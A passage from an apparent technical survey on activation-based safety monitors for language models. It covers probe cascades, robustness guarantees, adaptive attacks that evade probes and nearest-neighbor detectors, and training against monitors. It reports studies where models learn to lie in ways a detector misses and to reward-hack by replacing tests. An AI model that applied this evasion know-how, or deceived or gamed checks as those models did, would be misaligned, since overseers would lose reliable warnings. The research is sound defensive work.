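where C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the stages and f is the share of harmless inputs that reach the second. If the probe costs 0.1% as much as the large classifier and passes on 5% of inputs, the total is 5.1%. This is how a linear probe could cut computation more than tenfold. They trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests about biological weapons. The moving-average probe performed about as well as a separate classifier with 2% of the main model's computation, while the mean-pooled probe did worse than one with 0.6%. When the budget was below 5% of the large classifier's cost, the moving-average probe was the best first stage of all.

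The fraction f of inputs that the first stage of a cascade passes on depends on the traffic. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a probe with a threshold set to block 1% of one collection of instructions blocked 26% of the benign prompts in another. If that probe were the first stage, it would pass on 26 times as many benign prompts as planned on traffic like the second collection.

The more serious problem is that the classifier only checks inputs that the probe flags. If the probe catches 95% of attacks and the classifier catches 90%, and their errors are independent, the cascade catches 85.5%. An adversary who can reliably evade the probe doesn't have to evade the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues warned about this in 2025.

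The 2026 system in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* faced attackers who were targeting it. A probe screened all of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic and sent about 5.5% of it to a classifier. For those exchanges, the final score weighted the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. The paper puts the added computation at roughly 1%.

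Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the system with a linear probe in front. They found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that gets detailed answers to all eight of the test's forbidden questions. This is the best evidence that such a system can withstand deliberate attacks, but it is weaker evidence that the probe made the system more robust. Attackers found 0.005 serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, compared with 0.009 for an earlier cascade without a probe. Because they found only one, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, which includes the rates of all three earlier systems.

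Results on single probes don't support the general claim that probes are harder to fool. Anthropic argues that they are, because an attacker can't easily manipulate a model's internal representations, but the middle-layer probe in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts and none of 300 from an adaptive attack. The stronger argument for including a probe is that it makes different errors from an external classifier. In the 2026 study, the probe's scores on jailbreak attempts correlated less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores correlated with each other. Averaging the probe's scores with a small classifier's worked better than using either alone.

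Guarantees are harder to combine than scores. If a cascade raises an alarm only when both stages flag an activation, the guaranteed radius for that alarm is the smaller of the two stages' radii. Other designs can lose the guarantee. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (2022) shows that a common cascade of neural networks with proven radii can certify an input and still change its answer within the certified distance. One such cascade changed its answer on a nearby input for up to 88% of the inputs it had classified correctly and certified. The Gemini cascade has no common radius because its probe takes activations as input and its second stage takes text.

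### Pooling and cascades for centroid and nearest-neighbor monitors

The tests of pooling and cascades under attack used linear probes and small neural networks, so claims about how much these techniques would help centroid and nearest-neighbor monitors are mostly inference.

A centroid monitor that uses Euclidean distance or one shared covariance is a linear probe, so the same pooling arithmetic applies to it. If the monitor uses a separate covariance for each class or a one-class boundary, its scores grow with the square of the distance. A single unusual token could then dominate the maximum over tokens, which would probably cause more false alarms on long texts.

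A nearest-neighbor monitor can miss harmful tokens if it averages their activations before scoring. In the equal-averages example, suppose a text has two harmful tokens, at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), and the monitor uses k = 1. Averaging the activations first gives (0, 0), whose nearest stored examples are the benign ones at (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the monitor doesn't flag the text. Scoring each token separately flags both. Token-by-token scoring would need a reference bank of activations from similar positions, for the same reason that a probe fitted to last tokens did badly on all tokens.

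An operator can raise a linear monitor's threshold for long texts because its scores have no upper limit, but a nearest-neighbor monitor's share of votes can't exceed 1. A benign text with thousands of tokens may well contain one whose neighbors are all harmful. If the monitor keeps only the maximum score, no threshold can separate that text from a real attack. Averaging the few highest scores should help, and Ronchetti found a small gain on long texts when kNNGuard averaged its top two windows instead of taking the maximum (AUROC of 0.828 against 0.815).

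In a cascade, a nearest-neighbor monitor fits best in the second stage. Comparing one activation of 2,560 coordinates with every example in a bank of 65,000 takes about 166 million multiplications, while a linear probe needs 2,560. But if the linear probe runs first, an activation that evades it never reaches the nearest-neighbor monitor. In the shared example, the simple linear probe has a radius of 1.00 at (4, 3) and the nearest-neighbor monitor with k = 1 has a radius of 1.34. A cascade that needs both to flag the activation has a radius of 1.00, so the second monitor adds no resistance to evasion. If either one can raise the alarm, the adversary has to reach (3, 2), where the two boundaries meet, and the radius rises to 1.41. That gain is small, and it requires running both monitors on every activation and accepting the false alarms of both.

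## Misleading inputs: how far a guarantee on activations reaches

An adversary controls activations only indirectly, by choosing the prompt or image that the network processes. A robustness radius measured on activations therefore protects an operator only if small changes to the input can't move the activations far.

### Dividing the radius by the stretch

Let φ(x) be the activation that a network computes for the input x. The network has a Lipschitz constant of L if it never stretches the distance between two inputs by more than a factor of L:

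‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ ≤ L ‖x′ − x‖

If a monitor has a radius of r at φ(x), no change to the input smaller than r/L can flip its decision, because such a change moves the activation by less than L × r/L = r and so can't take it to the boundary. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) prove this for any classifier and any two measures of distance in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, though they call the theorem somewhat trivial.

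In the shared example, the nearest-neighbor monitor with k = 1 has a radius of 1.34 at the new harmful activation. If L is 10, the guaranteed input radius is 0.134.

The guarantee is a minimum for the true input radius, which depends on which directions the network stretches. Suppose the inputs also have two coordinates. One network multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and leaves the second unchanged, and another does the reverse. Both have L = 10, and for each we take the input that produces the activation (4, 3).

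| Monitor | Activation radius | Guaranteed input radius | True input radius, first coordinate stretched | True input radius, second coordinate stretched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple linear probe | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Centroid | 1.79 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| Nearest neighbor, k = 1 | 1.34 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

The linear probe is the easiest monitor to evade on the first network, because it uses only the coordinate that the network stretches, but it is the hardest to evade on the second. The centroid monitor has the largest activation radius but is only the second hardest to evade on both networks. So even by comparing exact activation radii, an operator can't tell which monitor is hardest to mislead with real inputs.

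### Text has no small changes

The argument suits images fairly well, because pixel values vary almost continuously and a small enough change to every pixel leaves a picture of a cat looking like a cat. Text, however, is made of discrete tokens, with no intermediate values between them.

One way to measure the distance between texts is to compare the vectors that a language model assigns to their tokens before its first layer. Suppose the guaranteed radius is 0.134 and every token in the prompt is at least 0.5 away from any alternative. The guarantee is true but useless, because only the original text is within the radius.

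Counting changed tokens is a more natural way to measure a change to the input. L is then the farthest that changing one token can move the activation, and a guarantee covers one change only if L is smaller than the radius r. If r is 1.34 and L is 10, r/L is 0.134, so the guarantee does not cover even one changed token.

Small edits can move activations a long way. *Latent Undertow* (2026) examines ordinary typing errors, which rarely stop a model from understanding what the user wants. A typo sharply rotates the activation at the changed token, but the effect fades quickly over the tokens that follow. A monitor that reads a later position should therefore have a smaller L for a typo in the user's message. However, these errors are accidental, and an adversary can search for edits whose effects don't fade.

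If the edits are very small, an operator could check all of them instead of using L. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10 million ways to replace one token in a 100-token prompt. Checking them all would take a lot of compute but is feasible. There are about 50 trillion ways to replace two tokens.

Even that would leave out the most important edits, such as those in the Gemini tests, where attackers rewrote whole requests as stories and changed nearly every token. Some one-word edits should change the monitor's decision, since adding "not" can turn a harmful request into a harmless one.

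### Large networks have no useful known L

Khan and colleagues note that computing L exactly is NP-hard even for a network with two layers. Multiplying together a bound for each layer takes less computation and gives a valid upper bound on L, but that bound can be much too large. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer reverses this. Together they leave every point where it was, so L is 1, but the product of their separate constants is 10 × 10 = 100.

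The error compounds with depth. If each of 30 layers has a bound of 2, the product is about a billion, so a radius of 1.34 on activations guarantees a radius of roughly a billionth of a unit on inputs.

A guarantee needs an upper bound on L, but the largest stretch measured on sampled pairs of inputs is only a lower bound, because some untested pair could have a larger one.

### The hope behind deep k-nearest neighbors

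Papernot and McDaniel (2018) applied nearest-neighbor voting to image networks' activations in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, years before kNNGuard. They reasoned that a misleading image's activations resemble those of its true class in early layers and those of the wrong class in later ones, so a classifier that checks every layer should detect the disagreement. To fool it, an adversary would have to make the image resemble the wrong class from the first layer on, which might require visibly changing what the image shows.

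Their classifier finds the 75 closest training images at each layer and counts, for each possible label, how many of those neighbors have a different label. It then compares each count with the counts for a held-out set of ordinary images. The share of held-out images whose count is at least as high measures how well the training data supports the label, and the classifier picks the label with the largest share. That share is also the credibility score, which should be low for anything unlike the training data.

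The first results were encouraging. The table covers MNIST, photographed house numbers (SVHN) and traffic signs (GTSRB). The ranges are for three standard attacks, all designed to mislead the network without taking the vote into account.

| Dataset | Ordinary images: network | Ordinary images: vote | Misleading images: network | Misleading images: vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 99.1% | 0.7–27.1% | 16.8–94.4% |
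| SVHN | 90.6% | 90.9% | 4.7–9.3% | 17.9–80.5% |
| GTSRB | 93.4% | 93.6% | 3.0–12.3% | 13.6–74.5% |

The vote barely reduced accuracy on ordinary images and recovered some accuracy on misleading ones in every case, though much less against some attacks than others. The low ends of the ranges fall between 13.6% and 17.9%, which is poor against attacks that weren't designed to defeat it.

Papernot and McDaniel also tried an attack that took the vote into account. It succeeded on 19.6% of the MNIST images and 70.0% of the SVHN images. They argued that this was less serious than it sounds, because the images on which the attack succeeded had become ambiguous or now showed a different digit.

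### The 2019 evaluation

A better test refuted that argument. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, rebuilt the MNIST classifier with the same settings and measured 98.83% accuracy on ordinary digits. When an adversary could change each pixel by up to 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy fell to 17.44%. At 0.3, it fell to zero. The changes usually left the original digit recognizable, although a few of the images could pass for another digit.

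The earlier attack, repeated with the same limit of 0.2, had left the same classifier with 88.91% accuracy. Both attacks took the vote into account. An operator who had seen only the earlier attack's result would have overestimated the classifier's accuracy under attack by a factor of about five.

Credibility scores didn't reliably catch the misleading images. Rejecting every image with a credibility below 0.1 lowered accuracy on ordinary digits to 91.15%, which is low for MNIST, and still let through 28% of the misleading images at the 0.2 limit and 43% at 0.3. The attack wasn't designed to produce high credibility, and one that was would probably get more images through. Sitawarin and Wagner still found credibility more informative than an ordinary network's confidence.

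### Why a vote can look stronger than it is

When a nearest-neighbor monitor scores an activation by vote, the score changes only when one stored example replaces another among the k nearest, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Many standard attacks follow the gradient. They may fail against a vote for this reason, and a researcher could easily mistake that failure for robustness.

The robustness radius doesn't depend on the slope of the monitor's score. In the shared example, the nearest-neighbor monitor's score is flat around (4, 3), while the centroid monitor's score slopes everywhere, yet the centroid monitor has the larger radius. The flat score makes the shortest path harder to find, but it doesn't make that path longer.

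This mistake is common in research on robustness. Khan and colleagues describe a re-evaluation of 49 defenses for image classifiers, in which a standard set of stronger attacks lowered accuracy below the reported figure for all but one defense, and by more than 30 percentage points for eight. In their own preliminary experiments, an error in how they set up the attack made their classifier look much more robust than it was, and they warn other researchers about it.

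### Voting on networks trained to resist

Sitawarin and Wagner, who had broken deep k-nearest neighbors, also tried to make neighbor voting work in *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019). They used activations from a single layer, kept k at 75, and varied how they trained the network. The most important variation was adversarial training, which includes misleading images in the training data with their correct labels.

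The table compares each network's own answers with a vote on its activations. The last two columns give the average length of the change an attack needed to cause a wrong answer, so higher is better.

| Dataset and training | Accuracy: network | Accuracy: vote | Change needed: network | Change needed: vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 98.78% | 98.70% | 1.47 | 2.11 |
| MNIST, adversarial | 94.70% | 97.26% | 2.91 | 3.04 |
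| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.99% | 93.01% | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.45% | 79.45% | 1.24 | 2.30 |

On CIFAR-10, the vote made the ordinary network easier to mislead but made the adversarially trained one much harder to mislead. The choice of network mattered far more than the choice of rule. Fooling the vote took a change 16 times as large on the adversarially trained network as on the ordinary one, though adversarial training lowered accuracy by about 14 points.

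The comparison between columns is less reliable than that between rows, because the researchers used one attack on the networks and another on the votes. They say the second attack probably didn't find the smallest changes. On another MNIST network, it had badly overestimated the change needed, and a different attack, run on the first hundred test images, lowered the average estimate to about 2.0.

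Measurements of stretching help explain the MNIST results. Around a typical test digit, the ordinary network stretched tiny changes by a factor of up to 26, compared with 1.8 for the adversarially trained network and 1.5 for an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. A vote on the autoencoder's activations was about as hard to mislead as one on the adversarially trained network's (3.07). The pattern isn't perfect, since another network had a stretch of only 2.1, but a change of only 2.09 was enough to mislead a vote on its activations. The radius matters too, and low stretch doesn't help if the classes are close together.

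Sitawarin and Wagner also produced a guarantee, using an autoencoder whose encoder has a Lipschitz constant of 1. They classified each digit by its single nearest neighbor in the encoder's activations. Because the constant is 1, a radius guaranteed on the activations is also guaranteed on the pixels.

| Where the classifier measures distance | Accuracy | Certified up to 0.5 | Certified up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
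| Pixels, with no network | 96.83% | 81.0% | 40.6% |
| First layer | 97.01% | 80.0% | 35.7% |
| Last layer of the encoder | 97.52% | 26.7% | 0.01% |

The guarantee was strongest without the network, which raised accuracy by less than a point. A limit on how much a network can stretch distances doesn't stop it from shrinking them, and each layer of this one brought the classes closer together.

### Prototypes on a network trained to stretch less

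Khan and colleagues recently tried the same idea with prototypes. During training, they added random noise to each image and penalized the network if the activation moved more than 0.032 times as far as the image did. They then froze the network and fit a classifier with one prototype per class to its activations.

The penalty worked well on MNIST. When an adversary could change each pixel by up to 0.2, the prototype classifier kept 52.9% accuracy, while every classifier on a network without the penalty fell to nearly zero. The results were weaker on color photographs, which included Imagenette, a set of ten easy classes from ImageNet.

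| Dataset | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Change needed without penalty | Change needed with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.8% | 98.1% | 1.57 | 2.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.2% | 76.5% | 0.194 | 0.194 |
| Imagenette | 76.4% | 67.2% | 0.387 | 0.414 |

On Imagenette, the classifier lost nine points of accuracy, and its robustness improved by less than the variation between runs. On CIFAR-10, the penalty helped in tests that limited the change to each pixel, but not by this measure.

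The researchers acknowledge that none of these results is certified. The theorem requires a bound that holds for every nearby input, but the penalty only discourages violations on random samples. After training, 25% of the sampled pairs on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 still exceeded the limit. The average stretch on CIFAR-10 was 0.081, about 2.5 times the target of 0.032, so dividing a radius by 0.032 would overstate the guarantee by at least that factor.

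Enforcing the limit more strictly reduces accuracy. With a penalty ten times as heavy, violations on CIFAR-10 fell to 40% and accuracy to 67.0%. On Imagenette, violations fell to 13% and accuracy to 30.7%.

A small L alone doesn't strengthen the guarantee. If a network halves all its activations, L halves, but so does every radius, and r/L stays the same. An operator needs a network that keeps the classes far apart relative to how much it stretches small changes, and this is much harder to train.

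The study also compared decision rules on the same frozen networks. Without the penalty, fooling the prototype classifier took larger changes than fooling a linear classifier on all three datasets (1.57 against 0.91 on MNIST, for example). With one prototype per class and ordinary distance, the boundary between any two classes is flat, as it is for a centroid monitor, so this result is not evidence that distance rules have better boundaries than linear ones. The advantage must come from where training placed the boundaries, or from the tests, which were not identical for the two classifiers. Under one of the stronger attacks on Imagenette, a support vector machine on the penalized network did best.

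### Tests on language models

Researchers have tested linear probes on language models against adversaries several times, mostly with poor results. Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026) found in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* that adversaries could defeat both probes and detectors of unusual activations. However, some probe designs held up better, and evasion lowered a model's performance on a complex task, writing SQL code.

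One-class centroid monitors are detectors of unusual activations, so this result is relevant to them too. A centroid monitor that uses two averages and ordinary distance is a linear probe, so it has a linear probe's weakness. *Revisiting JBShield* reports that an adaptive attacker with full knowledge of an earlier detector defeated it, and proposes replacing that detector with the Mahalanobis detector described in the section on centroid monitors.

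No one appears to have published a test of a plain nearest-neighbor vote on a language model's activations against inputs chosen to evade it. Azov and colleagues evaluated SALLIE on attacks from existing benchmarks. They describe an earlier nearest-neighbor detector for models that read both images and text, but its evaluation also focused on unfamiliar types of attack rather than attackers who target the detector.

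*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest test, of a monitor called MTK that uses neighbors without taking a vote. MTK stores the activations of 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts. At each layer, it ranks the stored examples by distance from the new prompt, so if the closest benign example has a rank of 40, then 39 malicious examples are closer. MTK averages the ranks of the ten closest benign examples at each layer, and a second algorithm flags any prompt whose sequence of averages is unusual compared with those of benign prompts.

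The researchers gave an adversary full access to the model and the detector, and designed a separate attack for each detector. The table gives the share of attacks each detector caught, with thresholds meant to flag 5% of benign prompts.

| Detector | What it uses | Ordinary attacks | Targeted attacks, Llama 2 7B | Targeted attacks, Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | Similarity to a refusal direction | 83% | 4% | 0% |
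| SaP | Several linear limits | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| HSF | Small neural network | 38% | 28% | 0% |
| MTK | Ranks of stored neighbors | 95% | 76% | 85% |

This difference is the best reason to think that a nearest-neighbor monitor might resist evasion on a language model. HiddenDetect, which compares activations with a single direction, is close to a linear probe, and it went from catching most attacks to catching almost none.

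Zhang and colleagues also estimate how often an attack both draws a harmful reply and escapes detection. Their estimates for MTK are 17% on Llama 2 and 13% on Vicuna, compared with 78% and 90% for HiddenDetect. They multiply the attack's success rate by its escape rate, which is accurate only if the two are independent. The true figures for MTK are lower if the prompts that escape it are mostly ones that have stopped working as attacks, and higher if they are mostly the effective ones.

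The bigger problem is that ranks, like votes, change in steps, so the adversary couldn't follow the slope of MTK's score and had to aim at three rough substitutes. Across 27 versions of the attack on Llama 2, MTK caught between 29% and 100%, so the result depends a lot on the details of the attack. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that MTK is robust because it captures a real geometric difference between benign prompts and jailbreaks. That may be true, but MTK may also have seemed robust because the substitutes were poor, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

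Deep k-nearest neighbors was in the same position in 2018. It had done well on MNIST against an attack that optimized a rough approximation of its vote, but an attack using a closer approximation then broke it under the same limit on each pixel. MTK could resist attack better because text gives an adversary less freedom than pixels do. Combining evidence from every layer could also help, though deep k-nearest neighbors combined evidence from several layers too, and its designers had expected that to protect it.

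## Fine-tuning with the monitor in the training signal

When a developer trains a network to get low scores from a monitor, the unwanted behavior can disappear, remain while monitors still detect it, or remain undetected. The last outcome is the worst because the developer is no longer warned about behavior that is still there. A low score from the monitor used in training doesn't show that the behavior is gone, because the score also falls when the behavior merely escapes that monitor.

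### Telling the outcomes apart

A developer first needs a measure of the behavior that doesn't depend on activations, such as human review, software tests or a classifier that reads the text. If the behavior persists, three monitors help show what has happened to the activations. The frozen monitor is the one used in training, with its weights unchanged. A held-out monitor is an independent one, fitted before training and never used in it. A retrained monitor is newly fitted to the changed network.

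| Frozen | Held-out | Retrained | Likely explanation if the behavior remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Works | The behavior is still detectable |
| Fails | Works | Works | The network adapted to one particular monitor |
| Fails | Fails | Works | The activations moved but still contain the information |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | These monitors no longer detect the behavior |

Duan found that ordinary fine-tuning often weakens a frozen probe, so the result in the third row can also occur without any pressure to evade the monitor. A second training run without the monitor in the training signal shows how much of the damage comes from ordinary fine-tuning.

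Whether a monitor still works after fine-tuning depends on the metric. Suppose fine-tuning moves every activation in the shared example five units to the left. The benign points are now at (−5, 0) and (−3, 0), and the harmful ones at (1, 0), (−1, 4) and (−1, 3). The simple linear probe flags first coordinates above 3, so it misses all three harmful activations. But its AUROC is still 1, and with the threshold moved from 3 to −2 it classifies all five points correctly. A developer who counted only alarms would wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had removed the harm.

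### Penalties with a gradient, and monitors that only rank answers

The most direct way to train against a monitor is to add its output to the loss:

L = L₀ + λ p(h)

where L₀ is the ordinary training loss, p(h) is a linear probe's probability that the activation h is harmful, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The slope of the penalty with respect to the activation is λ p(1 − p) w, so each training step pushes the activation straight against the probe's weights. The score can fall without a change in a single word of the output.

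A monitor can instead grade finished answers, and the developer then trains the network to make the better-scoring answers more likely. The loss contains only word probabilities, so it does not directly reward different activations for the same text. This removes the easiest route to evasion, but a network that tries many answers may still find bad ones that score well. Reinforcement learning, which works by trial and reward, was enough to make mean-pooled linear probes less effective in Gupta and Jenner's study.

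Papadatos and Freedman (2024) graded answers this way in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, applying a linear probe to a reward model, a separate network that scores answers for training. Penalizing the signs of sycophancy that the probe detected made several open models less sycophantic. *Features as Rewards* (2026) used probes to grade a model's attempts to correct its own false statements.

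### Preference training and supervised training on toxicity

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tried both approaches on Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training. They asked it to respond to toxic comments from the internet and used a text classifier to label the responses. They trained each linear probe on 500 responses, with mean pooling.

For preference training, the original model wrote five responses to each of 10,000 comments. The researchers labeled the response with the lowest probe score as preferred and the one with the highest as rejected. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred texts more likely relative to rejected ones. For comparison, they also used the text classifier to choose the pairs.

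In the supervised version, the researchers trained the network to predict 10,000 toxic comments and used a frozen probe's output as a penalty, with the gradient passing through the probe. When they used ten probes, they averaged the scores for preference training and alternated between probes for supervised training. The last three columns give AUROC.

| Training | Toxic responses | Training probes | Held-out probes | Retrained probes |
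|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference: text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preference: one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preference: ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Supervised: no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Supervised: one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Supervised: ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Before training, 22% to 23% of responses were toxic. Preference training on one probe removed over a third of that toxicity, and every kind of probe still detected most of what was left. Training on the text classifier instead removed slightly more, but the probes were then worse at detecting the rest.

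Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training on probe scores encourages the network to keep the features that the probe reads, because it has to distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones. Their setup doesn't fit this explanation well. The probe scored the original model's responses once, before training, and the network then learned from pairs of texts. Neither the probe nor the text classifier appears in the loss, so the network has the same task in both cases. The pairs picked using the probe may differ more clearly in the features it reads, but the study didn't test this.

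Two more ordinary explanations could account for much of the gap. The first is that the retrained probes may have had too few toxic examples to learn from. After training on the text classifier, the held-out probes, which the researchers had fitted to the old network, reached 0.866 on the new one. A linear direction that good therefore existed, but the retrained probes reached only 0.770. If they also learned from 500 responses, only about 55 of those were toxic, compared with about 115 before the network was trained.

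The gap between the AUROCs of 0.770 and 0.926 could also be due to chance. The toxicity rates come from 100 test responses. If the AUROCs do too, they rest on 11 toxic responses after training on the text classifier and 14 after training on one probe, and the gap is only about 1.6 standard errors. Wehner and Fritz ran each experiment with a single random seed and describe the results as noisy. There is firmer evidence that newly fitted probes still worked after preference training on a probe.

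The supervised results look different because the training text was fixed. The network couldn't change the toxic comments it was learning to predict, so it could lower the penalty only by changing the activations those comments produced. This mostly pushes the network to evade the monitor, although its behavior can also change if later layers use the same features. The penalty barely changed behavior. The drop from 38% to 35% amounts to three responses, and in a separate test with ten probes, increasing λ from 1 to 1,000 had no consistent effect.

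Wehner and Fritz believe that supervised training lowered the probes' scores but left toxic and non-toxic examples in the same order, so a lower threshold would restore much of the accuracy. Some of the order must have changed, though, because the training probe's AUROC, which depends only on the order, fell from 0.974 to 0.942. Scores may also have fallen overall, which would matter more to an operator with a fixed threshold, but AUROC doesn't measure that.

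Ten probes had no clear advantage over one in supervised training, and their advantage in preference training is hard to separate from noise. The probes did differ, with an average cosine similarity of 0.25 between two probes' weights. If two probes' weight vectors have the same length, a step directly against one probe's weights therefore lowers the other's score by only about a quarter as much. This makes a held-out probe a useful check even when it was trained on the same kind of data as the probe used in fine-tuning.

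### Refitting the monitor during training

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested gradient penalties on larger models and compared frozen probes with probes refitted after every training step. It used Mistral 7B, which was not trained to refuse requests, and a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed. Each model generated answers, and the loss pushed the probe's score for each token below the probe's threshold by a margin. A KL penalty, which grows as the model's token probabilities move away from the original model's, preserved its behavior on ordinary requests.

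The table shows the results for a single linear probe. The harm score is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of the answers to 40 harmful requests. The AUROC is for a new linear probe fitted after training, on its best layer.

| Probe during training | Mistral: harm | Mistral: new probe | Llama: harm | Llama: new probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Frozen | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
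| Updated after each step | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Fitted from scratch after each step | 0.09 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

When the probe was frozen, the penalty fell to zero, but the network kept giving harmful answers. Harmful and benign activations had shifted together in the direction opposite the probe's weight vector, much as in the shifted example, until the harmful ones fell below the threshold. The two classes remained separable, so a newly trained probe worked as well as the original had before fine-tuning.

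Refitting probably helps because the network can no longer evade the probe by shifting all its activations together. After each step, the researchers refitted the probe to the same labeled texts, run through the changed network, so a general shift would move the probe's boundary too. The network's own answers then get low scores only if their activations resemble those of benign texts. Merging the class averages would defeat every newly fitted linear probe, by the LEACE theorem, but 50 training steps did not merge them.

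The selected models trained against updated probes had low harm scores, but explicit refusals made up at most 1% of their answers. Many answers, particularly from Mistral, were disrupted text, and others reinterpreted the request, for example by answering a question about making a bomb with a recipe for a "bomb dish". In a similar experiment on honesty, the answers stayed coherent, and the share of honest answers from Qwen3-14B under pressure to lie rose from 47% to 63% with one linear probe and to 75% with 16.

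The improvement was also easily lost. When the researchers fine-tuned one of the improved Llama models on 400 harmless conversations, its harm score rose from 0.09 to 0.83. The standard Llama 3 8B, which has ordinary refusal training, scored 0.12 after the same fine-tuning. A developer who concludes that a behavior has disappeared should therefore check again after the next round of fine-tuning.

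The researchers measured the new probes' AUROC on labeled texts that the changed networks hadn't written. It shows that these networks still represent the difference between harmful and benign text, but it doesn't measure how many of their own harmful answers a monitor would catch at a 1% false alarm rate.

### Lie detectors in preference training

Monitors that only rank answers can also produce evasion. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) simulates a company whose cheap human labelers prefer a convincing lie to the truth. A linear probe flags suspected lies, which go to more expensive labelers who can recognize them. An undetected lie earns a reward of 2, a true answer earns 1 and a detected lie earns −1.

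If the detector catches a share t of all lies, whatever their wording, the average lie earns

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

This is less than 1 whenever t is above one third, so honesty should be the better strategy even against a mediocre detector, unless the network learns which lies the detector misses.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 65,000 questions, each with a true and a deceptive answer. They compared DPO, in which the model learns from fixed pairs of answers, with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model generates several answers to each question and learns from their rewards.

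| Training | Detector's recall | Answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

At a recall of 57%, the average reward for a lie would be only 0.29, so the model could not have gained from lying without learning which lies escape detection. The original model lied 22% of the time. Across all the GRPO experiments, lying rose sharply to over 85% once recall fell below about 70% to 75%. With DPO, it stayed below 25% at realistic levels of recall. DPO gives the model no feedback on its own answers, so the model has far less opportunity to discover the detector's weak spots.

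The KL penalty mattered most when the detector was mediocre. At a recall of about 70%, a weak penalty led to roughly 90% undetected lies, while a strong one brought lying close to zero. At a recall of about 90%, the penalty's strength mattered much less. Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors with a recall above 90%, training on fixed answers, a strong KL penalty toward an honest model, and held-out monitors. They doubt that a strong penalty is practical for the largest models, because developers of reasoning models use increasingly weak ones.

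The monitor in this study read the original model's activations, even when the trained model had written the answer. Fine-tuning therefore couldn't change the activations that a given text produced, and the trained model could evade the monitor only by writing different text. The results show how training can expose weak spots in a fixed monitor, but they don't measure how well a monitor works on activations that fine-tuning has changed.

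Many of the evasive lies scored just below the threshold but well above true answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them but raised more false alarms. Another result is less reassuring for stronger models. When Cundy and Gleave gave GRPO a reward model that learned the detector's verdicts more accurately, the detector needed a recall of about 75%, up from about 60%, to keep the network honest.

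### Penalties and screening against reward hacking

*Steering RL Training* tested monitors on reward hacking, which means getting the reward without doing the task. Qwen3-4B earned rewards for solving programming problems, but the researchers had left a loophole that let it replace the tests with its own. The original model almost never did so, but after reinforcement learning without a monitor, it cheated on 79% of problems.

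The study compared two uses of a monitor. A penalty takes away the reward for flagged answers, and screening removes those answers from training. Neither passes a gradient through the monitor. The researchers ran each version three times and identified cheating directly from the code, which makes their measure of behavior unusually reliable.

None of the three runs that used the linear probe as a penalty learned to cheat, but one of the three that used it for screening did. Screening failed when the probe flagged most answers, because few remained to learn from and the undetected cheating answers had a large influence on the next update. A monitor that used Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge the code had the same weakness, and two of its three screening runs learned to cheat.

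A penalty also has to be large enough. A correct answer earned 3.5, a well-formatted wrong one earned 0.5, and a flagged answer lost 3. If the monitor catches 90% of cheating, a cheating answer earns on average

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

which is still better than an honest failure. To make cheating worse than failing, the penalty has to exceed 3/t, where t is the monitor's recall, or 3.33 in this case. One of three runs did learn to cheat with a monitor whose verdicts the researchers had made wrong 10% of the time at random. Since there is no pattern in random errors, the network had nothing to learn about how to evade them. Cheating simply paid.

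The probe was only 80% accurate during training but prevented cheating better than this 90% accurate monitor. The researchers suggest that the probe may respond to early signs of cheating. Accuracy may also be the wrong measure, because it counts false alarms, while deterrence depends on recall. The judge was only around 50% accurate, but it caught 85% to 95% of cheating, and its penalty still gave protection. False alarms also do harm, since models trained with less accurate monitors solved fewer problems.

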